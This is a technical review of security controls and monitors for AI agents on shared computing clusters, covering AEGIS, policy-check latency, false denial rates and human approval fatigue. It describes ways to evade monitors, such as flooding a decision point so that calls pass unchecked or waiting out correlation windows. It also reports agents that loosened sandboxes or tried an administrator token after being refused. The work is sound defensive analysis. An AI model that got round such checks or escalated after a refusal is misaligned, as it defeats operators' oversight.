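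Parallel filesystems usually limit how much data each project stores but do little to limit the rate of metadata requests. Zheng and colleagues explain why limiting that rate per process or per account works poorly. Each tool call starts a new process, so under a per-process limit an agent that runs a thousand searches gets a thousand separate allowances. A per-account limit covers all of those searches, but also the user's own work and any other agents the user runs. If that limit is low enough to stop a flood of searches, it may also slow a legitimate job that opens files from hundreds of processors.

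A better unit might be the agent session, meaning every process that an agent starts for one task. A Linux control group is a set of processes that share limits on resources such as processor time and memory. Control groups can identify a session's processes on a single machine because new processes normally join their parent's group. But they don't ordinarily limit metadata requests to a remote server, so the filesystem would need its own way to count requests by session. It would also have to return a message instructing the agent to wait or combine its requests, since an agent that gets an unexplained error may retry and add to the load.

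### User separation at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024), in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*, describe a set of controls at MIT Lincoln Laboratory's supercomputing centre that make each user seem to be alone on the machine. The centre designed them for research code, which users often write without much thought for security, but they also prevent several of the problems with agents at Harvard:

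| Area | Control | Effect on an agent's mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Processes | Linux hides other users' processes and commands | Other users can't see a key in the agent's command line |
| Files | A modified kernel blocks access for "everyone" | `chmod 777` doesn't open a file to the whole cluster |
| Network | A firewall compares the users at both ends of a connection | Other users' programs can't connect to a server the agent leaves open |
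| Compute nodes | Only one user's jobs run on a node at a time | A job that exhausts the memory doesn't crash other users' jobs |
| GPUs | A script clears the memory after each job | The next user can't read leftover data |

Users can share files only through approved project groups, whose leaders decide who joins. The firewall lets a user connect to another group member's program if that member opts in. Slurm also hides other users' jobs, because job names and directories can reveal what a group is working on.

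The controls have drawbacks. When one user's jobs don't fill a node, the remaining processors stay idle unless that user has more work for them. Some users also find the approval process for project groups bureaucratic. Prout and colleagues report that the controls improved security and reliability, but they give no measurements.

They also list some remaining leaks, including file names in shared temporary directories and direct communication over InfiniBand, a fast network common on supercomputers. File names could matter more with agents, because another user might put a short instruction in a file name, which the agent would read when it lists the directory.

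Prout and colleagues write that their controls contain the damage from misbehaving code to one user's account. Alice's account includes both projects, so the controls keep her agent out of other users' files but don't stop it from carrying data from project B to project A.

### A separate username for each project

Isambard-AI and Isambard 3, two national supercomputers in Bristol, avoid this problem by giving each person a different Linux username for every project. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design*, describe the login process. If Alice had the usernames `alice-a` and `alice-b`, it would work like this:

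1. Alice runs a small program on her laptop, which opens a web page where she logs in through her university.
2. The site's identity service confirms who she is and looks up her usernames for all her active projects.
3. A certificate authority signs her SSH key and issues a short-lived certificate that lists those usernames.
4. Alice connects to a short address for project A, and the system logs her in as `alice-a`.

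An agent that she starts there runs as `alice-a`. If only project B's usernames have access to its files, the operating system blocks the agent from opening them, whatever the log contains. A Slurm plugin would also receive a user ID that identifies the project. The filesystem and the scheduler don't need to support tokens or agents, because both already check usernames.

The protection is weaker if the agent runs on Alice's laptop. Her certificate covers both usernames, so an agent that can use her SSH key could log in to project B. A certificate for only the chosen project would prevent this, but Alice would need another one whenever she switched projects.

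Strict separation would also interfere with some legitimate work. Alice's job in project A failed while reading `wing.h5`, a file in project B. Under this design, the job could not have opened the file unless project B had shared it. Alice would have had to copy the file or ask for an exception. That might be reasonable for sensitive data but annoying for a geometry file.

Alam and colleagues also describe "kill switches" that let an outside security team disconnect one user or shut down all SSH access. Disconnecting a user would stop both that person's work and their agent's. Projects and the access they grant expire automatically, and no administrator has access to everything.

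The team built the system in under six months, and 45 trainees used its web notebooks at the same time during a workshop. Alam and colleagues acknowledge that the many separate zones can be confusing and may become harder to manage as the service grows. Encryption did not yet cover the fast internal network or the parallel filesystem.

### AEGIS

Usernames can keep an agent out of project B but don't limit what it does inside project A. AEGIS, the monitor that Li and colleagues built, also checks the agent's actions there. It has four parts:

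1. **The constraint manager** stores a profile of what the agent may do. The profile covers the files it may access, the servers it may contact, the programs it may run, its time and memory, and whether it may exchange data with other projects or agents. A person can write the profile, a model can derive it from the task description, or the site can use a template. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the agent's Slurm job ID, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.
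2. **The attestation engine** runs on each compute node and records the agent's system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel, to record when the agent opens, reads or writes files, starts programs, connects to servers or sends data. By default, it sends a signed report every second.
3. **The policy verifier**, a central service, compares the reports with the profile and grades any violation. It also sends random challenges so that a node can't delay its reports unnoticed, and keeps a log that reveals tampering.
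4. **The containment enforcer** acts through Slurm, with a response that depends on the grade.

| Violation | Response |
|---|---|
| Minor | Slow the agent by limiting its processor time and memory with a control group |
| Moderate | Remove its access to shared storage |
| Severe | Suspend the job |
| Critical | End the job and cancel its credentials |

Because AEGIS monitors system calls, it also records which files a script opens. If Alice's agent runs `python fix.py` under a profile that covers only project A, and the script opens a file in project B, the verifier can report a violation. It would report the same violation even if the agent had a good reason to open `wing.h5`.

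The responses may affect more than the agent. For example, if the agent uses Alice's username, removing that username's access to shared storage could also interrupt her other jobs. Giving the agent its own username would avoid this.

### Correlation across agents

The verifier also combines reports from different agents. Suppose Alice's agent writes a file to shared storage, and minutes later another user's agent reads it and sends the contents to its model provider. Each agent may have stayed within its own profile. AEGIS raises an alert if one agent reads a path within a set time after another agent wrote to it.

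The rule also matches ordinary workflows that pass files between agents, so the profiles have to specify which exchanges are legitimate. An attacker could evade the rule by waiting until the time limit has passed. A longer limit would catch more of these attacks but would probably raise more false alarms on busy shared directories. The verifier also can't detect an exchange that involves an agent it doesn't monitor.

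### Tests of AEGIS

Li and colleagues ran four attacks on one 256-core compute node, three times each, with a report every second. AEGIS detected all 12.

| Attack | Median time to detection | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in a file on shared storage | 500.27 ms | 68 bytes |
| Planted text from another job on the same node | 500.13 ms | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | 500.19 ms | 519 bytes |
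| Cooperating agents | 500.19 ms | 503 bytes |

The detection times are nearly identical because the test started each attack halfway between two reports. They mostly reflect the wait for the next report, so with a report every ten seconds, detection took five seconds. They don't include the time needed to suspend or end the job.

A larger theft could send out much more data in half a second than these attacks did. At 100 megabits per second, for example, an agent could send about 6 megabytes. The small amounts in the table may reflect how the attacks were designed. Li and colleagues also ran them in a simulation, where they succeeded in sending out 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes. The first three amounts are the same as in the table, which suggests that those attacks had already sent everything they were designed to send.

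An AWS secret key has 40 characters and its key ID has 20, so both fit in 68 bytes and an attacker could receive them before the first report. Ending the job wouldn't disable the stolen key, and AEGIS could cancel the agent's own credentials without knowing about a key the agent had found in a file.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of AEGIS in the simulation to find out what each contributed. AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when they removed any one of these checks: limits on data volume, detection of sensitive files, correlation across agents, or recognition of known injection phrases. With only rules about file paths, it missed all four. Detecting each attack apparently depended on one particular check, so the result shows that the checks do different things, but not how often any of them would catch a new attack.

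AEGIS does not check for known phrases by default. Without this check, it caught three of the four simulated attacks and missed the compromised tool. Li and colleagues argue that attackers can evade such checks by disguising their text, so the perfect score in the simulation depends partly on a method they consider weak.

The researchers compared AEGIS with four simpler defences that they had implemented themselves. A filter for outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two of the four attacks, while an analysis of each agent's behaviour separately detected none. However, a sandbox can block an action before it happens, so it may protect the data better than AEGIS against the attacks it catches.

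AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions in six workflows, which included cooperating agents and one agent that came close to its limit on outgoing data. That is too few actions to show that false alarms are rare. Li and colleagues also chose the workflows themselves, and these resemble planned work more than a diagnosis that requires unexpected steps.

### The cost and reach of monitoring

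The verifier used about 0.04% of the node's processor time with a report every second. Recording system calls added more overhead. In tests that repeated one kind of call continuously, opening files took 24% longer, reading them 28% longer, and connecting to servers 4% longer. Li and colleagues treat these figures as upper limits because ordinary programs spend only part of their time on such calls. Agents that search directory trees all day would probably come closer to these limits than a long simulation.

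In simulations of larger workloads, the overhead rose from 1.1% with 10 agents to 4.0% with 500. It was 0.3% for jobs that mostly compute and 3.9% for jobs that mostly read and write data. In two of the 16 configurations, it was 5% or more. These results don't show how the central verifier would perform on a real cluster, and Li and colleagues say it isn't yet suitable for systems with thousands of nodes.

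AEGIS also depends on the kernel, the scheduler and the program that collects the reports being trustworthy. Even if they are, AEGIS would probably miss some direct transfers over InfiniBand, because it monitors the operating system's usual network calls and these transfers can bypass them. Prout and colleagues' firewall misses some of these transfers for the same reason.

An incomplete profile is a more ordinary weakness. If the profile lets the agent read all of project A and send data to an outside model, stealing A's data through that model would look like normal work until the theft exceeded the data limit. Li lists control over traffic between agents and models as a separate requirement for this reason.

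At many sites, the first obstacle to using AEGIS would be where the agents run. AEGIS ties each profile to a Slurm job, but the agents that Zheng and colleagues observed ran on Harvard's login nodes, outside any job. A site would have to move its agents into jobs or adapt AEGIS to login sessions. Moving the agents would also reduce the load on the login nodes, but Alice might then have to wait in the queue before her agent could diagnose her last failed job.

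## How much delay the checks add

A policy enforcement point holds each tool call until it receives a decision. The wait may range from a fraction of a millisecond to several hours, depending mostly on whether a rule, a model or a person decides. The half-second figure for AEGIS is the time it takes to detect an attack, and it doesn't delay the agent because AEGIS doesn't hold actions back.

### The parts of the delay

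When Alice's agent asks to submit a test job, up to five things can take time:

1. **Obtaining a credential.** The agent needs one before its first call and another when that one expires. SPIRE replaces certificates before they expire, so the agent normally waits only at the start. A design that exchanges tokens for every call would add this delay each time.
2. **The network trip.** The call travels to the decision point and the answer comes back. This takes almost no time on one machine, but often tens of milliseconds if the decision point is in a distant data centre.
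3. **Evaluating the rules.** Software looks up the relevant policy and compares the call with it.
4. **A model's judgement.** Some systems consult a language model about calls that the rules can't settle.
5. **A person's approval.** Somebody has to notice the request, read it and answer.

For a session of *n* calls, the total delay is roughly

*D* = *n* × (*r* + *p* × *m* + *q* × *w*)

Here *r* is the time to check the rules, including the network trip. A share *p* of the calls goes to a model, which takes time *m*, and a share *q* goes to a person, who takes time *w*. Obtaining credentials adds further time.

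The formula assumes that the agent waits for each decision before doing anything else. An agent that requests several calls at once may wait less if the checks run in parallel. The formula also requires average times, because a median can be misleading. If an engineer answers nine requests in one minute each but is asleep when the tenth arrives and answers it eight hours later, the median wait is one minute but the average is about 49 minutes.

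Checking a call in several places increases *r*. Surapani and colleagues rate the delay as low for a check next to the model and moderate for one at a gateway, but they give no measurements.

### Measurements of rule checks

Kodathala reports the lowest delay, 0.006 to 0.030 ms per decision, for aiAuthZ, the gateway that requires a signature on each user message. The language models in the same tests took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds per call. The paper describes a decision as a policy evaluation and two encrypted database writes. Those times would be remarkably short for two disk writes, so the timer may have covered little more than the policy evaluation.

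*AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes a program that runs on a developer's computer and checks tool calls against a file of rules. Its decisions took 0.198 ms on average, but the test had only 14 cases. The first case listed was the slowest, at 0.745 ms, perhaps because of start-up work. The other 13 averaged 0.156 ms.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, in which a signed "passport" lists an agent's permitted actions and limits. The agent's framework sends each tool call to an authorization service and waits for the response. The cloud version of the service took a median of 53 ms over 1,000 requests, and 99% of requests finished within 77 ms. The 53 ms consisted of roughly 20 ms to look up the passport, 15 ms to evaluate the rules, 10 ms to sign the decision and 8 ms to handle the web request. The service writes its audit log after it responds, so the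 agent doesn't wait for logging.

A local version of the same check needed no network but took a median of 174 ms, more than three times as long. Uchibeke attributes this to the time needed to start a Python process. A checker that kept running between calls would avoid most of that delay.

### Agent-Sentry's three layers

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) uses a language model only when faster checks can't decide, because a model is much slower than a rule. It checks calls that change something and lets reads through. For each call, the agent has to report where every argument came from, such as the user's request or an email.

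1. **A classifier.** The software turns these reports into a graph of how information moved between calls. A statistical model, trained on earlier harmless and hijacked runs, uses 17 features of the graph to estimate the probability that the call is malicious. The system allows the call if the estimate is below 0.33, blocks it if the estimate is 0.66 or higher, and otherwise passes it to the second layer.
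2. **A list of known values.** This layer compares sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, with values from earlier harmless runs. It allows the call if the values are familiar and come from trusted sources. It can't block anything, so it passes all other calls to the third layer.
3. **A model as judge.** The model reads the user's request, the proposed call, the sources of its arguments, a few earlier calls and short excerpts of any untrusted text involved. It then allows or blocks the call.

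The first two layers together took less than 10 ms per run, while each check by the model took 1.2 seconds. In a benchmark covering seven kinds of agent, including banking, shopping and GitHub agents, 3.1% of decisions reached the model. A run had two checked calls on average, so the model added an expected delay of about 0.07 seconds per run (2 × 0.031 × 1.2), compared with 2.4 seconds if it had checked every call.

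The model alone did about as well as the full system. It allowed 98.0% of harmless runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks, compared with 96.4% and 96.8% for the full system, so the first two layers mainly saved time in this benchmark. But the model's results depended on carefully tuned instructions. With simpler ones, it allowed 82.0% of harmless runs and blocked 75.5% of attacks.

The 3.1% figure is probably too low for a cluster. The share was 15.0% for the shopping agent, which often takes legitimate arguments from product listings that outsiders wrote. When Sequeira and Iqbal replaced the trained classifier with simple rules, 31.0% of all decisions and 53.2% of the GitHub agent's decisions reached the model. An agent that diagnoses cluster failures takes most of its arguments from logs and files, so its share would probably be closer to these higher figures.

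Some defences slow down the agent itself. In a comparison on existing benchmarks, an average run took 4.26 seconds with Progent, 4.30 seconds with Agent-Sentry, and 26.60 seconds with CaMeL, which has one model plan the task and a second, isolated model handle untrusted content.

### Why the measurements are not comparable

These figures can't show which system is fastest, because each one covers a different part of the delay:

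| System | Included in the time | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| aiAuthZ | Policy evaluation inside the gateway | The trip to the gateway |
| AgentWall | A decision on the developer's own machine | A person's answer, if the decision is "ask" |
| Open Agent Passport, cloud version | Lookup, rules, signature and web request handling | The trip between agent and service |
| Agent-Sentry's model | One complete model call | The agent's extra work in reporting its sources |

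The hardware also differed. AgentWall ran on a Mac, the cloud service on Cloudflare's servers, and Agent-Sentry's model on two graphics processors with 96 GB of memory each. The rules differed too. An Open Agent Passport policy typically contains three to eight rules, while a cluster's decision point might also have to look up project memberships and job records.

Each system's developers measured its delay themselves, and Uchibeke founded the company that operates the Open Agent Passport service. Kodathala compares aiAuthZ's time with that service's 53 ms, but aiAuthZ's time covers only a local calculation, while the 53 ms covers a complete cloud request. Kodathala's design puts the gateway on a separate machine, so in practice an agent using aiAuthZ would also wait for a network trip.

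A computing centre would learn more by timing its own system at a busy hour, from when the agent requests a call to when the tool starts.

### A 68-step incident

Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, tested how well agents repair faults in realistic applications on Kubernetes. They ran 3,000 trials with a limit of one hour each, and the agents took 68 steps on average. If each step is one tool call that needs a check, the formula gives these delays:

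| Arrangement | Calculation | Delay per incident |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on the same machine | 68 × 0.198 ms | 0.013 s |
| Cloud check | 68 × 53 ms | 3.6 s |
| Local rules, and a model for 3.1% of calls | 68 × (0.198 ms + 0.031 × 1.2 s) | 2.5 s |
| Local rules, and a model for every call | 68 × (0.198 ms + 1.2 s) | 82 s |
| Local rules, and one approval that takes five minutes (an assumption) | 68 × (0.198 ms + 1/68 × 300 s) | 300 s |

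The cloud figure uses a median because Uchibeke doesn't report an average. The figure also excludes the network trip. If each trip added 50 ms, the total would be 7.0 seconds.

Rule checks would hardly slow the agent. Zheng and colleagues measured a median rate at Harvard of about one command every 17 seconds. At that rate, a 53 ms rule check adds 0.3% to the time between commands, and a 1.2-second judgement adds about 7%. Judging every call would take 2.3% of the hour.

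The effect of an approval depends on when the agent needs it. In Fu and colleagues' trials, agents took a median of 3.3 minutes to issue their first correct repair action. If a person took five minutes to approve that action, a typical repair would begin after 8.3 minutes, and the service would be broken in the meantime. An approval for cleanup after the repair might not affect the service's users at all.

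An operator who wants faster repairs should therefore first try to shorten the wait for approvals. Halving the time of the cloud check would save less than two seconds per incident, while an answer from the engineer one minute sooner would save sixty.

### Caching decisions

A gateway can store a decision and reuse it for identical calls. This works best for frequent, harmless reads, such as asking whether a job has finished. If the gateway reused decisions for half of the 68 calls, it would save about 1.8 of the 3.6 seconds that the cloud checks add.

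This small saving comes with the risk that a stored decision will allow an action after someone has withdrawn permission for it. Suppose an administrator removes Alice from project B, and the gateway stores each decision for five minutes. At Harvard's median rate, her agent could issue about 18 more commands in that time, and the gateway would allow any that matched a stored decision.

Some decisions are especially unsuitable for reuse. Irreversible actions, such as deletions, should be checked every time. Calls that count towards a limit should be too, because reusing a decision might not update the total. Reusing a model's judgement would save more time than reusing a rule's result, but the judgement may depend on what the agent has just read, so the same call may need a different answer later.

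A safer option is to store a copy of the rules near the agent. The gateway still checks every call against the rules and the current totals, but avoids the network trip. It has to receive rule changes quickly. In one of Aravind's tests, run on a single computer, a new prohibition took effect mid-session without a restart. But a site with many gateways has to send each change to all of them, and a gateway that has lost its connection will keep using the old rules unless they expire.

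Surapani and colleagues recommend that decisions consider when the last check took place and whether anyone has since revoked the permission. They also suggest cancelling permissions as soon as a relevant event occurs, such as the end of the task. aiAuthZ has a simpler safeguard, in which an agent's authority lapses a set time after the user's last verified message. This limits how long forgotten permissions last, but would also interrupt long tasks unless the user kept sending messages.

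Permissions can also change while a call waits for a person to approve it, so the gateway should check the rules again after approval. This adds only one more rule check to a wait of minutes.

### Many agents at once

A decision point may slow down when it serves hundreds of agents instead of one. Uchibeke reports tests with about 1,000 simultaneous evaluations and says larger loads need separate testing.

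Suppose 500 agents work at Harvard's median rate, which gives about 29 calls a second. The average number of checks in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time per check:

- **Cloud rule check:** 29 × 0.053 ≈ 1.5
- **Model for 3.1% of calls:** 29 × 0.031 × 1.2 ≈ 1.1
- **Model for every call:** 29 × 1.2 ≈ 35

The first two loads are modest. Graphics processors can process several model requests at once, but 35 would probably slow each one or require more hardware.

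Calls also tend to arrive in bursts. A storage failure could make hundreds of jobs fail together, and their users' agents might all start work within minutes. Waiting times grow steeply as the checker nears capacity. In a simple queueing model where requests arrive at random and one checker handles them one at a time, the average time per request, including the wait, is *s* / (1 − *u*), where *s* is the average time for one check and *u* is the share of time the checker is busy. A 1.2-second judgement then takes 2.4 seconds on average when the checker is busy half the time, and 12 seconds when it is busy 90% of the time.

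Slurm's submission plugin is especially prone to this problem because only one copy of the script runs at a time. Harvard's seven million jobs in less than four weeks average about three a second. If users had submitted each job separately, a 53 ms check would have kept the script busy about 16% of the time. A 1.2-second judgement would have required almost four seconds of work for every second of submissions, so the queue would have kept growing. The true load is lower if some users submitted job arrays, which create many jobs from one submission.

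Running several copies of a gateway increases its capacity, but the copies need shared records. Kodathala warns that otherwise one copy may accept a signed message that somebody has already used at another. Rate limits also need shared records, since four copies that each allow 30 calls a minute would together allow 120. A shared store solves both problems, but contacting it adds a network trip to each decision, and that trip could easily take longer than aiAuthZ's 0.030 ms.

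### When the decision point doesn't answer

If the decision point is unreachable, the enforcement point has to either refuse the call or let it through unchecked. The Open Agent Passport refuses by default. Operators can set it to allow calls during development or a migration, and the audit log records this.

Refusing actions while the decision point is down is safer, but it stops all of the agents' work. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. The outage may also have the same cause as the incident an agent is trying to repair. If a network fault has taken down both `checkout` and the decision point, the agent can't repair `checkout`.

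Allowing calls when the decision point doesn't answer keeps the agents working, but it also lets an attacker disable the checks. Someone who controls one agent could flood the decision point with requests until it stopped answering, then carry out an action the rules would have blocked. On a shared cluster, the damage could spread beyond that agent's tenant.

During an outage of the decision point, a site could have the gateway use its stored rules to allow reads within the current project for a few minutes and refuse all changes. The gateway could still keep the agent out of project B, because it can verify the project label in a signed token without contacting the decision point. Kubernetes and file permissions would also remain in force. For urgent changes, an engineer would need a separate way in that doesn't depend on the decision point.

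Most work can continue if the model that judges difficult calls is down but the other checks still run. Without its model, Agent-Sentry left 3.1% of decisions unresolved when it used the trained classifier and 31.0% when it used simple rules. A gateway could refuse the unresolved calls or send them to a person.

The enforcement point also needs a time limit after which it treats the decision point as unreachable. A limit close to the normal response time would cause many needless refusals. About 5% of requests to the Open Agent Passport's cloud service took longer than 63 ms. If the limit were 63 ms and slow responses were independent, an agent making 68 calls would have a 97% chance of at least one refusal (1 − 0.95⁶⁸). With a limit of 77 ms, which about 1% of requests exceeded, the chance would still be about 50%. A limit of a second or more would avoid most of these refusals and delay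 the agent only when a response was unusually slow.

The error message should state that the decision point is unavailable and specify when to try again. Some agents at Harvard responded to permission errors by loosening file permissions or their own sandboxes, and an agent that mistakes an outage for a permission problem might do the same.

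## What wrongly refused actions cost

A check can refuse a legitimate action even when every part of the system is running, because a rule is too narrow or a model misjudges the request. The false denial rate is the share of needed actions that the check refuses:

*f* = needed actions refused / all needed actions

The rate of wrongly refused actions depends heavily on which actions are counted. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in a sandbox and needed no review. A separate agent reviewed the other 720 and refused seven. Even if all seven refusals were mistakes, the rate would be about 0.07% of all actions but about 1% of reviewed actions. The 1% figure is more relevant to an agent that repairs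 services, because nearly all of its repairs would need review.

Papers also differ on what counts as a refusal. Sharma and colleagues use "deny" to mean asking the user, so a wrong denial in their system interrupts the user with a question and delays the action.

False denials need to be measured separately from drops in task completion, because an agent may finish its task by another route after a false denial, or fail without any refusal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately for CAPER, a check on coding agents' shell commands. The study pairs each of 102 dangerous tasks, in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, with a safe twin that has the same request and command but a harmless tool. Any block on a twin's command is therefore a mistake, and CAPER wrongly blocked commands in 1.0% of the twins.

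On another benchmark, agents safely completed 48.6% of tasks with CAPER and 57.4% with no check. Many of these tasks do damage if the agent carries them out in the obvious way, so the gap of 8.8 percentage points isn't a false denial rate. Agents declined or stopped to ask before doing any harm in 19.1% of tasks with CAPER and 9.1% without it.

### How refusals add up

If a task needs *n* actions and each has the same independent chance *f* of a false denial, the chance of at least one is

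1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

The agents that Fu and colleagues tested on Kubernetes took 68 steps on average. If each step is a needed action, the results are:

| False denial rate | Expected refusals in 68 actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 6.6% |
| 0.4% | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1% | 0.68 | 50% |
| 5% | 3.4 | 97% |

To keep the chance of any refusal below 5%, the check could wrongly refuse only about one needed action in 1,300.

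Wrong refusals are probably not independent, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake every time it applies. Podala Narasimha's sample policy, for example, would refuse every attempted restart in a test namespace. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) gives some evidence of such clustering, though from office and customer-service tasks. The paper's system raised false alarms in 22 runs. In 15 of them, the user had authorized a recipient only in free text, which the system did not use for its list of permitted recipients. In the other seven, the policy was ambiguous.

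Wrong refusals affect fewer incidents when they are clustered, but they can do more harm in each. Suppose a rule wrongly refuses seven of the 68 actions in one incident out of ten, and none in the others. The average rate is still about 1%, but only 10% of incidents contain a refusal, instead of the 50% expected if refusals were independent. In those incidents, repeating the action doesn't help, and the agent may be unable to finish.

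Small tests can't rule out error rates high enough to matter. AEGIS raised no alerts on 42 legitimate actions, but a system with a true error rate of 6.9% would make no errors on 42 actions 5% of the time (0.931⁴² ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the result is compatible with any rate up to about 7%. This calculation assumes independent errors, and the 42 actions came from only six workflows, so the real uncertainty is larger. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 legitimate actions without an error.

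### Measurements on infrastructure tasks

Researchers have published very few false denial rates for agents that operate infrastructure. Incident response benchmarks mostly measure whether the agent repairs the fault and whether it stays within bounds.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests each agent on a live Kubernetes application while introducing about 60 faults in an hour, many of them overlapping. The benchmark starts the agent every two minutes with the full alert history and the agent's own saved notes. A policy layer checks the target of every change, limits the agent to the benchmark's own resources, and records attempts at forbidden operations, such as deleting the benchmark's namespace or reading protected secrets.

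For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for connecting it with the right alerts, a third for identifying the cause, and a third for repairing it in time. If the agent attempts even one forbidden operation, the benchmark halves its score for the whole run. None of the ten methods attempted one. The best score was 41.3 out of 100, and no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

This scoring penalizes the agent for requesting a forbidden action but doesn't penalize the policy layer for refusing a necessary one. If the layer wrongly rejected a repair, the agent would lose the points for that repair, as if it had never tried. The main results don't include a false denial rate.

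In one case study, Claude Code identified the affected service, made two configuration changes that didn't help, and then proposed a patch that the policy layer rejected. The agent reached the correct remedy, returning to the previous version, two minutes before the benchmark ended the fault, too late for the repair to take effect. The rejection isn't clearly a false denial, because the patch was not that remedy, and the two earlier configuration changes also took time.

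*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) includes 54 normal operations among its 313 test cases to check whether a system is usable at all. The benchmark was fixed before any system ran on it, which is good practice. But a system that allowed all 54 operations could still wrongly deny up to 5.4% of normal operations in general.

Refusals can also come from the model's provider, and a site can't fix these by changing its own rules. Fu and colleagues report that the provider's safeguards against cyberattacks occasionally blocked legitimate repair work. Retrying usually worked, but they counted a task as failed after three failed retries.

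Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed 1,794 studies and lists dependable operation by agents among the field's main gaps in evidence.

### Error rates in coding agents

Better figures are available for coding agents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether to allow each action, in place of the user. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders only those.

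| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions refused, in 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, in 52 real cases where the agent overstepped its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to leak data allowed, in 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false denials but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is also uncertain because it is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 30%.

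Even a 0.4% rate of wrong refusals would give a 24% chance of at least one in 68 independent actions. The chance would be lower if many of those actions skipped the classifier, as reads and edits inside the project do. It could be higher on a cluster, where an agent that diagnoses failures takes most of its job numbers, paths and service names from tool results. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results, which protects it from text planted in them. But if the user never named a job, the classifier can't distinguish a job number the agent found in the scheduler's records from one it invented.

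Estimates of how often dangerous actions are missed vary widely with the test. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites outside testing of auto mode that found a miss rate as high as 81%, with 36.8% of actions outside the classifier's scope. According to Wu and colleagues, an outside stress test of auto mode used requests with ambiguous targets and scope. Such requests are common in operations work.

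Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions it had to judge, in a sample they compared with users' own approvals. The remaining 0.9% is probably an upper estimate of false denials, since users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't. In artificial tests, the reviewer stopped 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's instructions.

A low false denial rate means little without the rate at which dangerous commands are allowed. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, one safety model blocked none of the dangerous commands and none of their safe counterparts.

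CAPER can keep the rates of missed dangerous commands and wrongly refused safe ones low because it judges a command's effects as well as its text. The command `make clean` may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't mention. CAPER saves a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command with the network off, and gives a model a short report of what changed. If the model refuses the command, CAPER restores the snapshot and explains the refusal to the agent. With the report, the model blocked 84.3% of the dangerous commands and 1.0% of their safe counterparts. Without it, the same model blocked 61.8% of the safe counterparts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 3.9% of them, but it ran with a different classifier model from the one Anthropic tested.

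The 1.0% and 3.9% rates represent one twin and four twins, too few to rank the two systems. The drop from 61.8% is much stronger evidence that checks make fewer mistakes when they can observe an action's effects. But many infrastructure commands can't run in a sealed container. A Kubernetes restart or Slurm submission takes effect on another machine, so restoring the container doesn't reverse it.

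### A refused repair during an outage

If a check wrongly blocks Alice's agent from reading a log, she gets her diagnosis later. If it wrongly blocks the repair of a broken service, everyone who uses the service waits. The average false denial rate counts both errors equally, and it probably understates the rate for repairs, which look more dangerous than reads. If one action in ten changes something and all of a classifier's false denials fall on those actions, an overall rate of 0.4% means a rate of 4% for changes.

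A wrongly refused action can also delay a repair. The faults in SRE-Marathon lasted 4 to 12 minutes, so a refusal that made the agent wait for its next two-minute turn would use up between a sixth and a half of the time available for a repair.

After a refusal, an agent may stop, ask a person or try another route. Of the seven refusals in the Codex snapshot, four led to a safer alternative and three to a question for the user. Anthropic likewise returns the reason to the agent and tells it to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. With this feedback, a false denial usually results in one retry.

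But what an agent tries after a refusal isn't always safer. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an agent that tried to call an operation that deletes calendar data. A gate refused it seven times. In its final report, the agent said the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup file. Some agents at Harvard reacted to permission errors by loosening safeguards. A false denial can therefore push an agent with a legitimate task towards more dangerous actions than the one it first requested.

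Claude Code stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, then asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. Codex stops after three in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI. These limits also help locate faulty rules. If each action had an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly refused, three given actions would all be wrongly refused about once in 16 million cases. Three refusals in a row therefore almost certainly mean that the agent is persisting with something forbidden or that a rule is systematically wrong, and either deserves a person's attention.

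### Human approval

Asking a person to approve an action is an alternative to refusing it outright, but it only works if the person reads the prompt. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts concern harmless commands. In a more direct test described on the same page, an outside company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

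Anthropic has an interest in this result. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and an engineer responsible for a production service might be more careful. Still, the decline within a session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue, and a site that prompts users about every action will probably see a similar decline.

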